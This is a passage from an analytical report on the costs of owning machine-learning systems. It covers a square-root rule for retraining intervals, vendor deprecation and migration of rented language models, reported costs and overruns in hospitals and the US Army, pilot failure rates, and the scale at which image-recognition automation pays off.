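Later experiments show how much accuracy an owner can lose by never updating. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis divided three real datasets into 100 successive batches and compared a model they never retrained with others they retrained after an alarm. The model that was never retrained predicted flight delays correctly 54% of the time, and the best retrained model 62%. The figures were 64% and 73% for electricity prices, and 53% and 80% for types of forest. These results are in batches, not months, so they don't show how fast a model goes out of date either. An owner has to measure that on the system itself, with the sample checks described in the previous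 section.

### A simple rule for when to retrain

Suppose an update costs $C$, and the monthly loss from staleness starts at zero after each update and grows by $g$ every month. If the owner updates every $T$ months, the monthly loss rises steadily from zero to $gT$, so it averages $gT/2$. Spreading the cost of the update over the same months gives a total monthly cost of

$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{gT}{2}.$$

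The first term falls as $T$ gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{g}}$$

If an update costs $20,000 and the monthly loss grows by $1,000 a month, the best interval is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3 months.

| Months between updates | Updates, per month | Staleness, per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $500 | $20,500 |
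| 3 | $6,667 | $1,500 | $8,167 |
| 6.3 | $3,175 | $3,150 | $6,325 |
| 12 | $1,667 | $6,000 | $7,667 |
| 24 | $833 | $12,000 | $12,833 |

The total cost changes slowly near the best interval, so a rough estimate of $g$ is good enough. If the loss actually grew by $2,000 a month, an owner who still updated every 6.3 months would pay only 6% more than necessary.

At the best interval, the losses since the last update add up to $C$, the cost of an update. An owner can therefore keep a running total of the losses and update when it reaches $C$, without predicting $g$.

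### What one update costs

Computing is usually a small part of $C$. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) also counts collecting and cleaning data, the experts who deploy and maintain the model, and the extra risk that comes with any new version. The table estimates the cost of an update for an insurer that trains its own letter-sorting model. The quantities and the hourly rate for approval are assumptions, and the other rates come from earlier sections.

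| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new training labels at $11.58 | $11,580 |
| 500 new test labels at $11.58 | $5,790 |
| 500 GPU-hours at $3 | $1,500 |
| Two weeks of engineering to gather data, train and compare models | $9,240 |
| Approval by managers and lawyers, 10 hours at $100 | $1,000 |
| Three days of engineering for the rollout | $2,772 |
| **Total** | **$31,882** |

If accuracy falls by half a percentage point a month, the model misroutes about 104 more letters each month than the month before. At $5 a letter, $g$ is $521, and the rule gives an interval of about 11 months between updates. About 6,400 extra misrouted letters would cost as much as one update.

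Cheaper labels make more frequent updates worthwhile. If the insurer used its clerks' logged corrections as training labels and paid only for the test labels, an update would cost $20,302 and the interval between updates would fall to about nine months. Ren, Yen and Li (2024), in *Self-Labeling in Multivariate Causality and Quantification for Adaptive Machine Learning*, use a later event to label an earlier one automatically. They found this more cost-effective than full manual labelling, but only in a simulated experiment.

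Stricter approval, by contrast, lengthens the interval between updates. If a specialist validator spent two weeks on each new version, at a cost of about $8,900, the interval would rise to between 12 and 13 months.

An update also needs enough time to pay for itself. If the model is $a$ months old and the system has $H$ months left, one update now saves $g\,a\,H$. Updating the insurer's 11-month-old model would take almost six months to recover its $31,882 cost, so the insurer should not update the model if it plans to replace the whole system in the spring.

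### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that losses grow steadily, so it works poorly when a change is sudden. If the insurer moves refunds to claims on 1 March, the full loss starts that day, and an update scheduled for September is too late. Because the insurer knows about this change in advance, it can prepare the new labels in February. When a change comes from outside, the running total of losses will at least rise faster and trigger an earlier update.

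If labels take $d$ months to arrive, even a brand-new model is already $d$ months out of date. Under steady drift, this adds $g\,d$ to the monthly cost. With $g$ at the $1,000 used above, a three-month delay adds $3,000 a month, almost half of the original $6,325. More frequent retraining can't remove that cost, so the owner would do better to pay for quicker labels.

Retraining can also make a model worse. In one of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's artificial datasets, the model they never retrained answered practically every question correctly. With two alarm systems that triggered 32 and 22 retrainings on average, accuracy was only 93% and 85%. Each new model was trained only on the latest batch, which probably had little in common with the questions.

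Vela and colleagues mention other risks, such as a model losing what it learned earlier, and write that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining. An owner can guard against a bad update by testing the old and new models on the same labelled examples and keeping the old one ready to restore. A full test is necessary because retraining can change answers unrelated to the drift. If one update in four fails the test and the owner has to start again, each successful update costs $26,667 on average instead of $20,000, and the best interval between updates becomes 7.3 months.

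### Schedules, alarms and cost-aware methods

Retraining on a fixed schedule is the easiest to plan and staff. An alarm-triggered system retrains the model whenever a program detects a statistical change in the data or the error rate. Cost-aware methods also compare the expected improvement with the cost of retraining.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared all three methods with the best possible schedule in hindsight. The table shows how much more each method cost than that schedule, averaged over a range of retraining prices.

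| Data | Cost-aware threshold | Fixed schedule, tuned on past data | Two alarm systems | Never retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 157% and 286% | 17% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 86% and 100% | 141% |
| Forest types | 26% | 38% | 57% and 74% | 189% |

On the electricity and forest data, the alarms triggered retraining too often. For electricity, the two alarms triggered about 12 and 20 retrainings, when the ideal was between two and three. For flight delays, they triggered about 11 and 24 against an ideal of 25, so the first retrained too rarely and the second probably retrained at the wrong times. The fixed schedule matched the cost-aware method on flight delays but not on electricity, where never retraining would have been much cheaper.

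The comparison favours the cost-aware method because it calculates the loss from staleness with the same formula that the method is designed to minimise. The method's average accuracy was lower than that of the alarms on electricity (68%, compared with 72% and 73%) and forest types (66%, compared with 80% and 76%), although the paper's abstract describes it as more accurate on real data. The method saved money by accepting more errors, which is sensible only if the owner has priced those errors correctly.

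Regol and colleagues instead forecast how accurate the present model and possible new ones will be, using the records of a few earlier models. Their method retrains if doing so would cost less even on a pessimistic forecast. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, although they write in the abstract that it did so on all seven. Its advantage over the next best method ranged from 18%, on photographs of wild animals, to less than 0.1%, on fake restaurant reviews.

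In their electricity results, the best retraining policy depended heavily on the cost of an update, which they measured against the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. When an update cost 90% of that amount, the best policy was never to retrain. When it cost 10%, the best policy retrained 5.6 times on average and raised accuracy from 66% to 83%. By the same measure, the insurer's $31,882 is about 31% of the cost of misrouting every letter for a month.

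For a firm with one or two models, these methods are probably more trouble than they are worth. The firm could set a schedule with the square-root rule and use the running total to decide whether to move an update earlier or later. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested a more elaborate version of the running total, with a threshold tuned on past data. This version cost 5% more than the ideal on flight delays, 28% more on forest types and 40% more on electricity, but much less than the alarms did in every case.

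### Rented models expire

A customer who rents a language model doesn't retrain it, but has to switch to another when the vendor withdraws it. Vendors withdraw old models because each one they keep running uses computing capacity. According to Anthropic, the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

The policies in the table come from OpenAI's deprecations page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the lifecycle pages of Microsoft and Google Cloud. The last example is from Google's list of changes to its Gemini API.

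| Vendor | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, shutdown on 30 November |
| Microsoft | 60 days, with the retirement date normally set at launch, 18 months ahead | Two GPT-4o versions: replaced by GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026 |
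| Google | No set number of days | Gemini 3.7 Flash: released on 13 August 2026, replaced on 8 October |

Notice can be shorter than the policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving users three months' notice instead of six. The policy allows exceptions for safety and compliance, but OpenAI doesn't give a reason for this one on the page.

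Some vendors replace models automatically, which prevents an outage but can change the answers without any error message. Google now sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. On 1 December it announced automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon, a seven-week-old model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Microsoft also upgrades its standard deployments automatically. Customers can switch this off, but then their software stops working on the retirement date, which Microsoft won't extend.

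Customers who paid for fine-tuning can lose that work too. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the model they came from. From 6 January 2027, even its active fine-tuning customers can't start new training jobs on the self-service platform. As of May 2026, Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until October 2027, almost nine months longer than OpenAI. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't face this deadline, because nobody can withdraw their copy.

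### What a migration costs

At minimum, a team has to change the model's name in the software, test the important features and release the new version. Testing is the hard part. Google Cloud's migration guide warns that the effects of a new version are hard to predict without testing it on the team's own prompts. A new model can score better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of migration in open-source applications, cites research that found that overall scores hid such failures.

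Settings can also stop working. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected any request that includes "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. A firm that used it to keep answers consistent must now do that through the prompt.

Few measurements of the effort exist. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at the company Tursio took a couple of months. Tursio then adopted a fixed procedure that cut the time to a couple of weeks. It runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, repeats this until everything passes, and checks the current workload for new faults. These are calendar times at one company, and the number of people involved is not reported. If one developer worked full time, the cost would fall from $38,500 to about $9,240. The first migration would have taken nearly all of a 60-day notice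 period.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen language-model products that has had to migrate to a new model roughly every 12 months. Each migration affects every product built on the old model. If each product took a developer two weeks to migrate, migrating 12 products would cost about $111,000 a year.

A two-week migration would cost the insurer almost exactly as much as a year of tokens on Opus 5.5 ($9,250). Anthropic promises to keep that model available until at least 22 September 2027. If the insurer had to move once a year after that, four such migrations in five years would have a present value of about $33,000. The insurer could probably finish each one in a few days, since it has one short prompt and 500 labelled test letters. Three days of work and ten test runs would cost about $3,000.

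Sometimes a customer can't use the recommended replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer that must process its data in Canada writes that the newer models appear to run only in the United States, the European Union or an unspecified location. Such a customer may have to change vendors or run its own model, which would cost far more than rewriting prompts.

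### Shutting a system down

Before switching a system off, an engineer has to find every program and department that uses the model's output, move them to something else, cancel the contracts, revoke the access keys and delete customers' letters from the training files and monitoring tools. Lawyers have to decide which records the firm must keep.

The insurer would spend $18,480 on four weeks of engineering and an assumed $5,000 on legal advice. Keeping five years of scanned letters for another seven years would cost $2,100, at the 2 cents per gigabyte per month used earlier. Running the old model alongside its replacement for a month would add $771 in tokens. The total is about $26,400, or $20,600 in present value if the shutdown comes after five years. An owner with its own server could sell it to recover some of this cost.

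A shutdown without a replacement would cost much more. The model saves the insurer's clerks about 100 hours a day, so each working day without it would cost $3,000 in extra staff time. A gap of 21 working days would cost $63,000, assuming the insurer could find enough clerks to do the work.

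## What have organisations actually spent, and how well did they predict it?

Published figures range from $6,397 for three months of a nursing tool to $62.1 million for a cancer system that its owner shelved. Almost all cover only part of the cost, and few organisations publish their original forecast alongside the final cost. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in children's medical imaging, reports no known published analysis that covers every step from evaluation before launch to safety monitoring afterwards.

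### What hospitals have reported

Duke University's health system spent $217,138 validating a tool that identifies patients at high risk from chronic kidney disease and integrating it into clinical work. Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017), in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, estimated that repeating the work at every American multihospital system would cost $38.8 million. That is about 179 times the cost at Duke, so they evidently expected each system to spend as much as Duke had.

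Duke's newer system, Scout, uses a language model to search and summarise a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts its API charges at $130,898 for 80,465 tasks over 11 months. That figure excludes the cost of staff, infrastructure and the randomised trial that came before the wider launch.

A forecast of Scout's yearly bill would have depended heavily on when it was made. Over the whole period, charges averaged about $2,800 a week, or $144,000 a year. In the busiest week, soon after the system-wide launch, they reached $11,926, a rate of $620,000 a year. By late September the average cost per task had fallen from $1.12 to $0.25. At that cost, the busiest week's volume would come to about $138,000 a year.

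Counting users wouldn't have helped much to predict the cost either. In one week in June, tasks rose 55% while active users rose only 9%, and the most active fifth of users accounted for 60% of the cost. How much of a patient's history a task searched mattered more. Tasks that searched the whole history cost $3.70 each on average, compared with $0.49 for those that searched the last 30 days, so Duke removed the whole-history shortcut.

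Stanford's medical centre estimated first-year savings of $6 million from a similar system, ChatEHR (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). For the chat interface, it multiplied the number of users by minutes saved and a median hourly salary. The paper calls such savings "soft" because staff spend the time on other work and the hospital still pays them.

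The same problem affects *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, which covers three hospitals in Taiwan. The hospitals spent $6,397 on generative AI in three months and saved an estimated 1,436 to 2,913 nursing hours. If an hour is worth $10, the net value was $7,963 to $22,733. One full-time engineer at the Taiwanese salary in the Pegatron study would cost $9,375 over the same period, which is more than the low estimate of net value.

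*Development and preliminary evaluation of an AI-enhanced three-dimensional integrated quality model* gives one of the more complete budgets, for an operating-room system in China. It estimates an initial cost of ¥3,152,000 (roughly $440,000) and annual costs of ¥703,000. Staff training accounts for ¥639,000, or 20%, of the initial cost. The study reports a first-year gain of ¥158,000, but this includes ¥1,608,000 of indirect benefits. Counting only direct savings, the hospital would lose ¥1,450,000 in the first year and recover its investment after about 22 months.

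*Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* (Burns, Chen and colleagues, 2025) projects what the University of Michigan's hospital would pay in token charges if GPT models replaced its existing billing models. The estimates range from $115,000 to $4.6 million a year, depending on the GPT model. About 90% of the total comes from one area, where each note would go through 1,000 separate classifications. If staff first sorted the notes so that each went through only 100, the top figure would fall to about $870,000.

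The worst overrun was at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which in 2012 began using IBM's Watson software to build a system to advise cancer doctors. Auditors from the University of Texas System reported in 2016 that 12 extensions had raised IBM's first contract from $2.4 million to $39.2 million. The centre paid outside firms $62.1 million in all and then put the project on hold. The sixteenfold increase isn't purely a forecasting error, because the extensions also paid for extra work.

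### The Army's estimate of upkeep

Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024), in *Planning for AI Sustainment*, estimated what the US Army would pay to maintain a model that recognises targets from a vehicle's sensors. Their formula multiplies the hours each maintenance task takes by an hourly rate and adds up the results for all tasks, events and models. The estimate for nine armoured brigades over 20 years is about $30.2 million if contractors do all the work, and nearly $11.6 million less if soldiers do the routine work.

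The listed hours show what the money is spent on. Suppose a brigade has one large training rotation and two smaller exercises a year, with one retraining at each, and pays contractors' rates.

| Task | Hours a year | Cost a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the model and its data | 640 | $44,800 | 42% |
| Collecting and labelling data | 560 | $33,600 | 31% |
| Renewing and certifying the model | 180 | $21,600 | 20% |
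| Retraining | 104 | $7,040 | 7% |
| **Total** | **1,484** | **$107,040** | |

These tasks add up to $17 million or $18 million over the system's life, and about $22 million with 2% yearly inflation. The published total is much higher, so it probably includes more events than the text describes.

The hourly rates are also doubtful. Cruickshank and Kohtz price a contractor's data scientist at $60 an hour at the home base, which is about what American data scientists earn. A contractor would charge more to cover benefits, management and profit. They price soldiers' time at salary plus a few dollars for training, which leaves out benefits and the other work those soldiers would have done. They present the hours and rates as illustrations, and the Army hadn't spent any of this money.

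### The accounts side by side

The table includes one more account from the review of children's imaging, a platform running four AI tools.

| System | Amount | Kind of figure | What it counts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke kidney tool | $217,138 | Reported cost | Validation and integration | Running and upkeep |
| Duke Scout | $130,898 over 11 months | Usage logs at list prices | API charges | Staff, training, infrastructure |
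| Taiwanese nursing tool | $6,397 over 3 months | Reported cost | Generative AI charges | Development and support staff |
| Chinese operating rooms | ¥3,152,000, plus ¥703,000 a year | Estimate | Integration, training, maintenance, quality tools | Retirement |
| Four-tool imaging platform | $1.7 million over 5 years | Estimate | Labour, internal costs, yearly service | No split between these items |
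| Michigan billing | $115,000–4.6 million a year | Projection | Token charges | Staff and upkeep |
| MD Anderson | $62.1 million | Audited payments | Outside firms | The centre's own staff and equipment |
| US Army | $30.2 million over 20 years | Projection | Labour to maintain the models | Hardware and other software |

An average of these amounts wouldn't mean much because they measure different things, and a single figure could easily mislead a reader. Scout's 11-month bill, for example, is lower than the cost of the kidney tool only because it leaves out the cost of everyone who built and supported Scout.

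### The spending that project budgets omit

A vendor's invoice can be a small part of the cost of a large rollout. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians software for writing up their visits, at no apparent extra charge per user. The health system needed a ten-person team for installation, training and support. If all ten worked full time and each cost as much as a software developer, at the rate used earlier, the team would cost $2.3 million a year, or about $960 per clinician.

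Scout's compulsory training course took about 11 minutes, and 2,671 people had finished it by early August 2026, which adds up to about 490 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time cost $49,000, or 37% of the API bill. About 590 of those people hadn't yet used Scout.

Changing how people work takes longer. Suppose the insurer's 21 clerks each spend two days in training, at a total cost of $10,080. The insurer then runs the old and new processes side by side for four weeks, with clerks still sorting every letter by hand, which forgoes $60,000 of expected savings. For the next 42 working days, clerks need 6 minutes to check each answer instead of 3, which costs another $63,000. The total is about $133,000, or 81% of the bare-bones implementation cost of $165,000. Only the training is new spending. The rest is savings that arrive late, and a forecast that assumes full savings from the first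 day leaves out this delay.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this delay occurs because a broadly useful new technology pays off only after firms invest in intangible assets, such as new procedures and trained staff. Company and national accounts record the hours that go into these assets but mostly omit the assets themselves. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve. It dips at first because people are spending time on work that produces nothing to sell, then rises as the firm benefits from assets that its accounts left out.

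"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure if the intangible assets tied to computer hardware and software are counted. That figure reflects decades of ordinary computing, so it is weak evidence about the cost of adopting AI.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on AI directly, using Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI was associated with an average productivity loss of 1.33 percentage points. When they corrected for the kinds of firm that choose to adopt, the estimated loss was as high as 60 points. That estimate depends on strong statistical assumptions and is too large to use in a budget, but both results suggest that productivity falls at first. Early adopters later grew faster, as the theory predicts.

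A firm can't use the J-curve to predict how deep its own dip will be, and a rise may not follow. It can also be hard to tell what caused an improvement. Natarajan and colleagues cite a surgical centre that introduced AI together with reviews of how staff prepared rooms between operations. Monthly cases rose 7%, but the study couldn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the reviews. If the gain depended on both, the total should include the cost of both.

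### Adding the projects that fail

An organisation also pays for the pilots it abandons. If a pilot costs $P$ and a share $s$ of pilots go live, the pilot spending behind each live system is

$$\frac{P}{s}.$$

If pilots cost $200,000 each and one in four goes live, an organisation spends $800,000 on pilots for each live system. That is more than the five-year engineering cost of about $720,000 in the bare-bones case.

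The result depends on the failure rate, and the best-known figures measure different things.

**The 95% figure** comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. It draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses gathered at conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. Of the organisations, 60% had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. One in four of those that did succeeded, which matches the example above. Even that ratio is a rough guide, because the sample is small and success was judged partly by what users and executives said. By comparison, 40% of organisations had deployed general chatbots.

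RAND's 2024 study, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* by Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry, is often cited for a failure rate above 80%. The study attributes that rate to "some estimates", citing a 2022 Fortune article, and didn't measure it. RAND interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, and those interviews can't show how often projects fail.

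S&P Global's 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people in North America and Europe found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. It also found that the average organisation had dropped 46% of its proofs of concept before putting them into use. The 46% is closest to what the formula needs, though it relies on respondents' memories. A proof of concept is also a test, so dropping one that fails is often the right decision.

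Among health-care AI systems that went live, 50% to 57% miss their projected savings or clinical improvements, according to *Bayesian Analysis of AI-Driven Cost Savings in UK and Australian Health Care*. A system that misses its projections may still be worth keeping, so this rate doesn't belong in the formula.

| Failure rate used | Pilot spending per live system, at $200,000 a pilot |
|---|---|
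| 95%, as people usually quote MIT | $4,000,000 |
| 80%, as people usually quote RAND | $1,000,000 |
| 75%, from MIT's organisations that ran pilots | $800,000 |
| 46%, from S&P Global's proofs of concept | $370,000 |

Stopping failing projects early can save more than improving the odds of success. Suppose a $20,000 test on old data would reveal two of the three failures before their pilots began, and never reject the good idea. The firm would spend $80,000 on four tests and $400,000 on two pilots, or $480,000 per live system instead of $800,000.

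### Percentages without data

Vendors and consultancies often publish pie charts that divide the total cost of owning an AI system into fixed shares for data, computing, staff and maintenance. Few of them report how many systems they studied or what those systems cost. No single division could fit every system, because computing alone ranged from about 2% to 62% of the total cost in the image-recognition projects described earlier.

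A spending breakdown is useful only if it gives the total cost, the period, the kind of system and whether it includes staff time. Without the total, a reader can't tell whether a large share for maintenance means that upkeep was expensive or that the launch was cheap.

Rules that link cost to savings are no better. Sahni and co-authors, most of them at the consultancy McKinsey, wrote that "in our experience" implementing AI in health care costs 1.0 to 1.5 times the annual savings. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, replied that existing evidence doesn't support this ratio. The rule also doesn't work for estimating cost, because it would put the cost of a project that saved nothing at zero.

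Cost ranges in medical journals can be just as weak. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* puts implementation at $100,000 to $500,000 and yearly software maintenance at $20,000 to $100,000. It cites one reference for both ranges, and in the same passage describes economic analyses as "conspicuously absent" from the literature. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* gives €10,000 to €100,000 a year for one application's licence, excluding deployment. A buyer could use a tenfold range to decide whether to ask for a quotation, but it is too wide for setting a budget.

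Figures also change as people repeat them, so it is safer to check the original source before relying on one. The Duke team's 2017 paper gives $38.8 million for all multihospital systems, but the 2024 comment gives nearly $40 million as the cost for all US hospitals. At the original $217,138 each, the cost for 5,000 hospitals would be more than $1 billion. Burns and colleagues wrote that a GPU server can cost more than $200,000, and Natarajan and colleagues later cited this as the cost "in one instance".

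### Why forecasts miss, and what helps

Many forecasts leave out whole categories of cost, as the table of accounts shows. *Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care* (Morse, Bagley and Shah, 2020) calls deployment cost an underappreciated barrier and proposes criteria for estimating it before a hospital commits to a model. Forecasts can also include the right costs but assume the wrong amount of use, as many token budgets did in 2026 and a budget for Scout might have done.

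Forecasts of benefits have also been badly wrong. Sendak and colleagues' 2024 comment cites a 2005 estimate that shared electronic health records would yield $77.8 billion a year. The US government invested $30 billion, but the effect on health systems' finances was minimal.

Cost data cover far more ordinary IT projects than machine-learning projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one in six overran by an average of 200%. The rest must have finished about 8% under budget on average, so adding 27% to every budget would be too much for most projects and far too little for those with large overruns. The projects cost $167 million on average, and smaller ones may behave differently.

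Competition between suppliers makes low estimates more likely, because a customer who picks the cheapest of five bids will often pick the firm that most underestimated the job. In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2014) names customers' focus on low prices as a major reason for overruns. He also concludes that the ranges estimators give are usually too narrow and that no single estimating method is best.

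Jørgensen finds good evidence for two inexpensive practices. The first is to use records of similar past projects and a checklist of tasks that people tend to forget. For a machine-learning system, the checklist should include training users, running two processes at once, checking answers and shutting the system down. The second is to have several people estimate separately and then combine their estimates. They should do this before anyone mentions a target price, because a number heard early tends to pull later estimates towards it.

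Reference-class forecasting uses the costs of past projects to set a new budget. The insurer would list its last ten software projects and divide each final cost by the first approved budget. If eight of the ten came in at or below 1.4 times their budgets, it would multiply a new $300,000 estimate by 1.4 and set aside $420,000. This corrects for the insurer's usual optimism even if no one knows what the new estimate left out.

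The method needs enough similar projects, and few organisations have finished ten machine-learning systems. Ordinary software projects are a reasonable guide to the integration work but a poor guide to labelling or token use, which are better estimated from a small trial. A short record can also leave out the worst outcomes. If one project in six goes badly wrong, there is a 16% chance that ten past projects include no such failure.

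## At what scale does a system pay for itself?

A system pays for itself once it does enough work to cover its fixed costs. For a custom image-recognition system, that can mean taking over the same task from more than 200 people. A rented general model can pay off at a much smaller scale, because the customer doesn't have to train it. The customer still has to connect it to the business and check its answers.

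### A bakery with five bakers

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a small bakery. It employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and checking that ingredients haven't spoiled is about 6% of their work. A camera and a model could do the checking, but the bakery would save only about $14,000 a year, with a present value of about $65,000 over five years. Even the bare-bones engineering described earlier costs $0.72 million over that time, eleven times as much.

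A bigger bakery would save more with the same system. Measured as an amount of work $n$, the minimum viable scale is

$$n=\frac{F}{s-v}$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost per year, including the cost of building the system spread over its life. The staff cost saved per unit of work is $s$, and the machine cost per unit is $v$. If the unit is one baker, $s$ is $2,880 a year and $v$ is under $50. With bare-bones engineering, $F$ is about $159,000 a year, so the bakery would need 56 bakers to break even. With the full project, $F$ is $631,000 a year, and it would need 223.

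### The 2024 study

To find out how common the bakery's problem is, Svanberg and colleagues picked out 420 tasks that image recognition could do, such as checking whether a tray holds the right items, from the US government's catalogue of about 19,000 work tasks. They then asked workers who knew each task for the highest error rate someone could have and still count as qualified to do it. They got nine answers per task on average.

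The answers determined how accurate each system had to be, and the cost formula gave the price of a system that accurate. National data on wages and firm sizes gave the cost of having people do the same work. In the model, a firm automates a task if the system costs less than the workers over five years.

In the results, 36% of jobs had at least one task that image recognition could do, but only 8% had one worth automating. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of all compensation in US businesses outside farming, and 23% of that pay went to tasks worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

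Changing any one cost assumption raised the share from 23% to 33% at most. The cases tested included engineering at a fifth of the price, data at half the price and a system that lasts ten years. In the bare-bones case, where data and computing are free, the share rose to 49%.

The main finding, that most firms are too small to build such systems, is more reliable than the exact figure of 23%. The study assigns every task the same engineering cost, taken from the single IBM project. About 40% of the tasks need an accuracy above 95%, a range where the cost equation has no data. The study also divides each worker's pay among tasks by the catalogue's importance ratings, which may differ a lot from the time each task takes.

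### Why costs have to fall so far

Cutting a system's price makes it worth building only for those additional firms that found the old price slightly too high. Suppose five groups of firms each account for 20% of the pay for a task. Over five years, the task is worth $10,000 to each firm in the first group, $100,000 in the second, $1 million in the third, $10 million in the fourth and $100 million in the fifth. A $3 million system is worth building in the top two groups, which have 40% of the pay. Halving its price to $1.5 million adds no firms. The price has to fall below $1 million to bring in another 20% of the pay, and below $100,000 to bring in the next 20%.

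Real firms are spread more smoothly, but the pattern is similar. Svanberg and colleagues simulated costs that halve every year from 2022, and the share of vision work worth automating rose from 23% to 50% by 2026. Those four halvings cut costs to a sixteenth and added an average of about seven percentage points each. Doubling the value of the system's work had the same effect as one halving, raising the share from 23% to 30%.

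### The 2026 study and partial automation

In the 2024 study, a firm could either automate a task completely or not at all. Li and colleagues added a third option, in which a cheaper, less accurate model does part of the work and people do the rest.

They measure the work in a task by its uncertainty. If $H_{\text{task}}$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, $H_{\text{AI}}$ what remains after the model's answer and $H_{\text{req}}$ what the job tolerates, the share of labour saved is

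$$r=\frac{H_{\text{task}}-H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}}-H_{\text{req}}}$$

with a maximum of 1. A choice between two equally likely answers starts with an uncertainty of 0.69. If the job tolerates 0.10 and the model gets down to 0.20, the model saves 0.49/0.59, or 83% of the labour.

The last part of the saving takes the most data and computation. In one set of experiments, a small model trained on 25,000 images saved about 80% of the work of sorting images into two classes. Raising that to 91% took four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large. With 500 classes, the small model saved only 35%.

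Measured by pay, 10.8% of vision work was worth automating at firm level, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. The firms that would automate are large, so their share of the pay is much higher than their share of the number of firms.

The fall from 23% to 11% must come from the studies' different assumptions, not from automation becoming less attractive, because giving firms an extra option can't make fewer tasks worth automating. Besides the more frequent retraining and higher engineering wages mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues assume that eight people label each image, price a separate model for each part of a task, and require the accuracy of a typical worker instead of the worst acceptable one.

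Partial automation may also save less than Li and colleagues estimate. Their formula assumes that a person can start where the model stopped, without first working out whether to trust it. The insurer's clerks spend 3 of the original 10 minutes checking even a correct answer. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which giving radiologists a model's predictions didn't always make their diagnoses more accurate.

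### Sharing one system among many firms

A vendor can build one system and sell it to every firm that has the same task, so each customer pays only a small part of the fixed cost. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed a single system for the whole American economy, the share of pay for vision tasks that was worth automating rose from 23% to 88%. In the later study, the share rose from 10.8% to 96.7% with one system per industry group, and to 99.6% with one for the whole economy.

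Sharing a system also weakens the later study's argument that partial automation is often the best long-run choice. When the whole economy shares it, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points, because the last few percentage points of accuracy cost little per customer.

These percentages leave out the cost of serving each customer, which matters in the bakery example. The image-recognition system priced earlier costs about $3.5 million over five years, or $760,000 a year. If each small bakery saves $14,400 a year, the savings from 53 bakeries cover that cost. But the vendor also has to sell the service to each bakery, install a camera and adjust the system to the local flour bins. If that costs $5,000 a year per bakery, the vendor needs 81 customers. If it costs $14,400 or more, the savings can't cover the system's cost, however many customers the vendor has.

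Svanberg and colleagues expect such obstacles to slow the spread of shared services. They cite a success rate as low as 20% for business software sales. At that rate, a vendor would have to pitch to about 400 bakeries to sign up 81. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and firms may refuse to share the images needed for training. Brookings says the 88% depends on vendors keeping prices competitive, and warns that a market with such high fixed costs may end up with a single provider.

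### Has the fixed cost already collapsed?

Both studies assume that each task needs its own fine-tuned model. General models now do many language and vision tasks without custom training, so their customers share the fixed cost of one model across thousands of tasks. If these models perform well enough, the 23% and 11% figures apply to a way of building systems that many firms no longer need.

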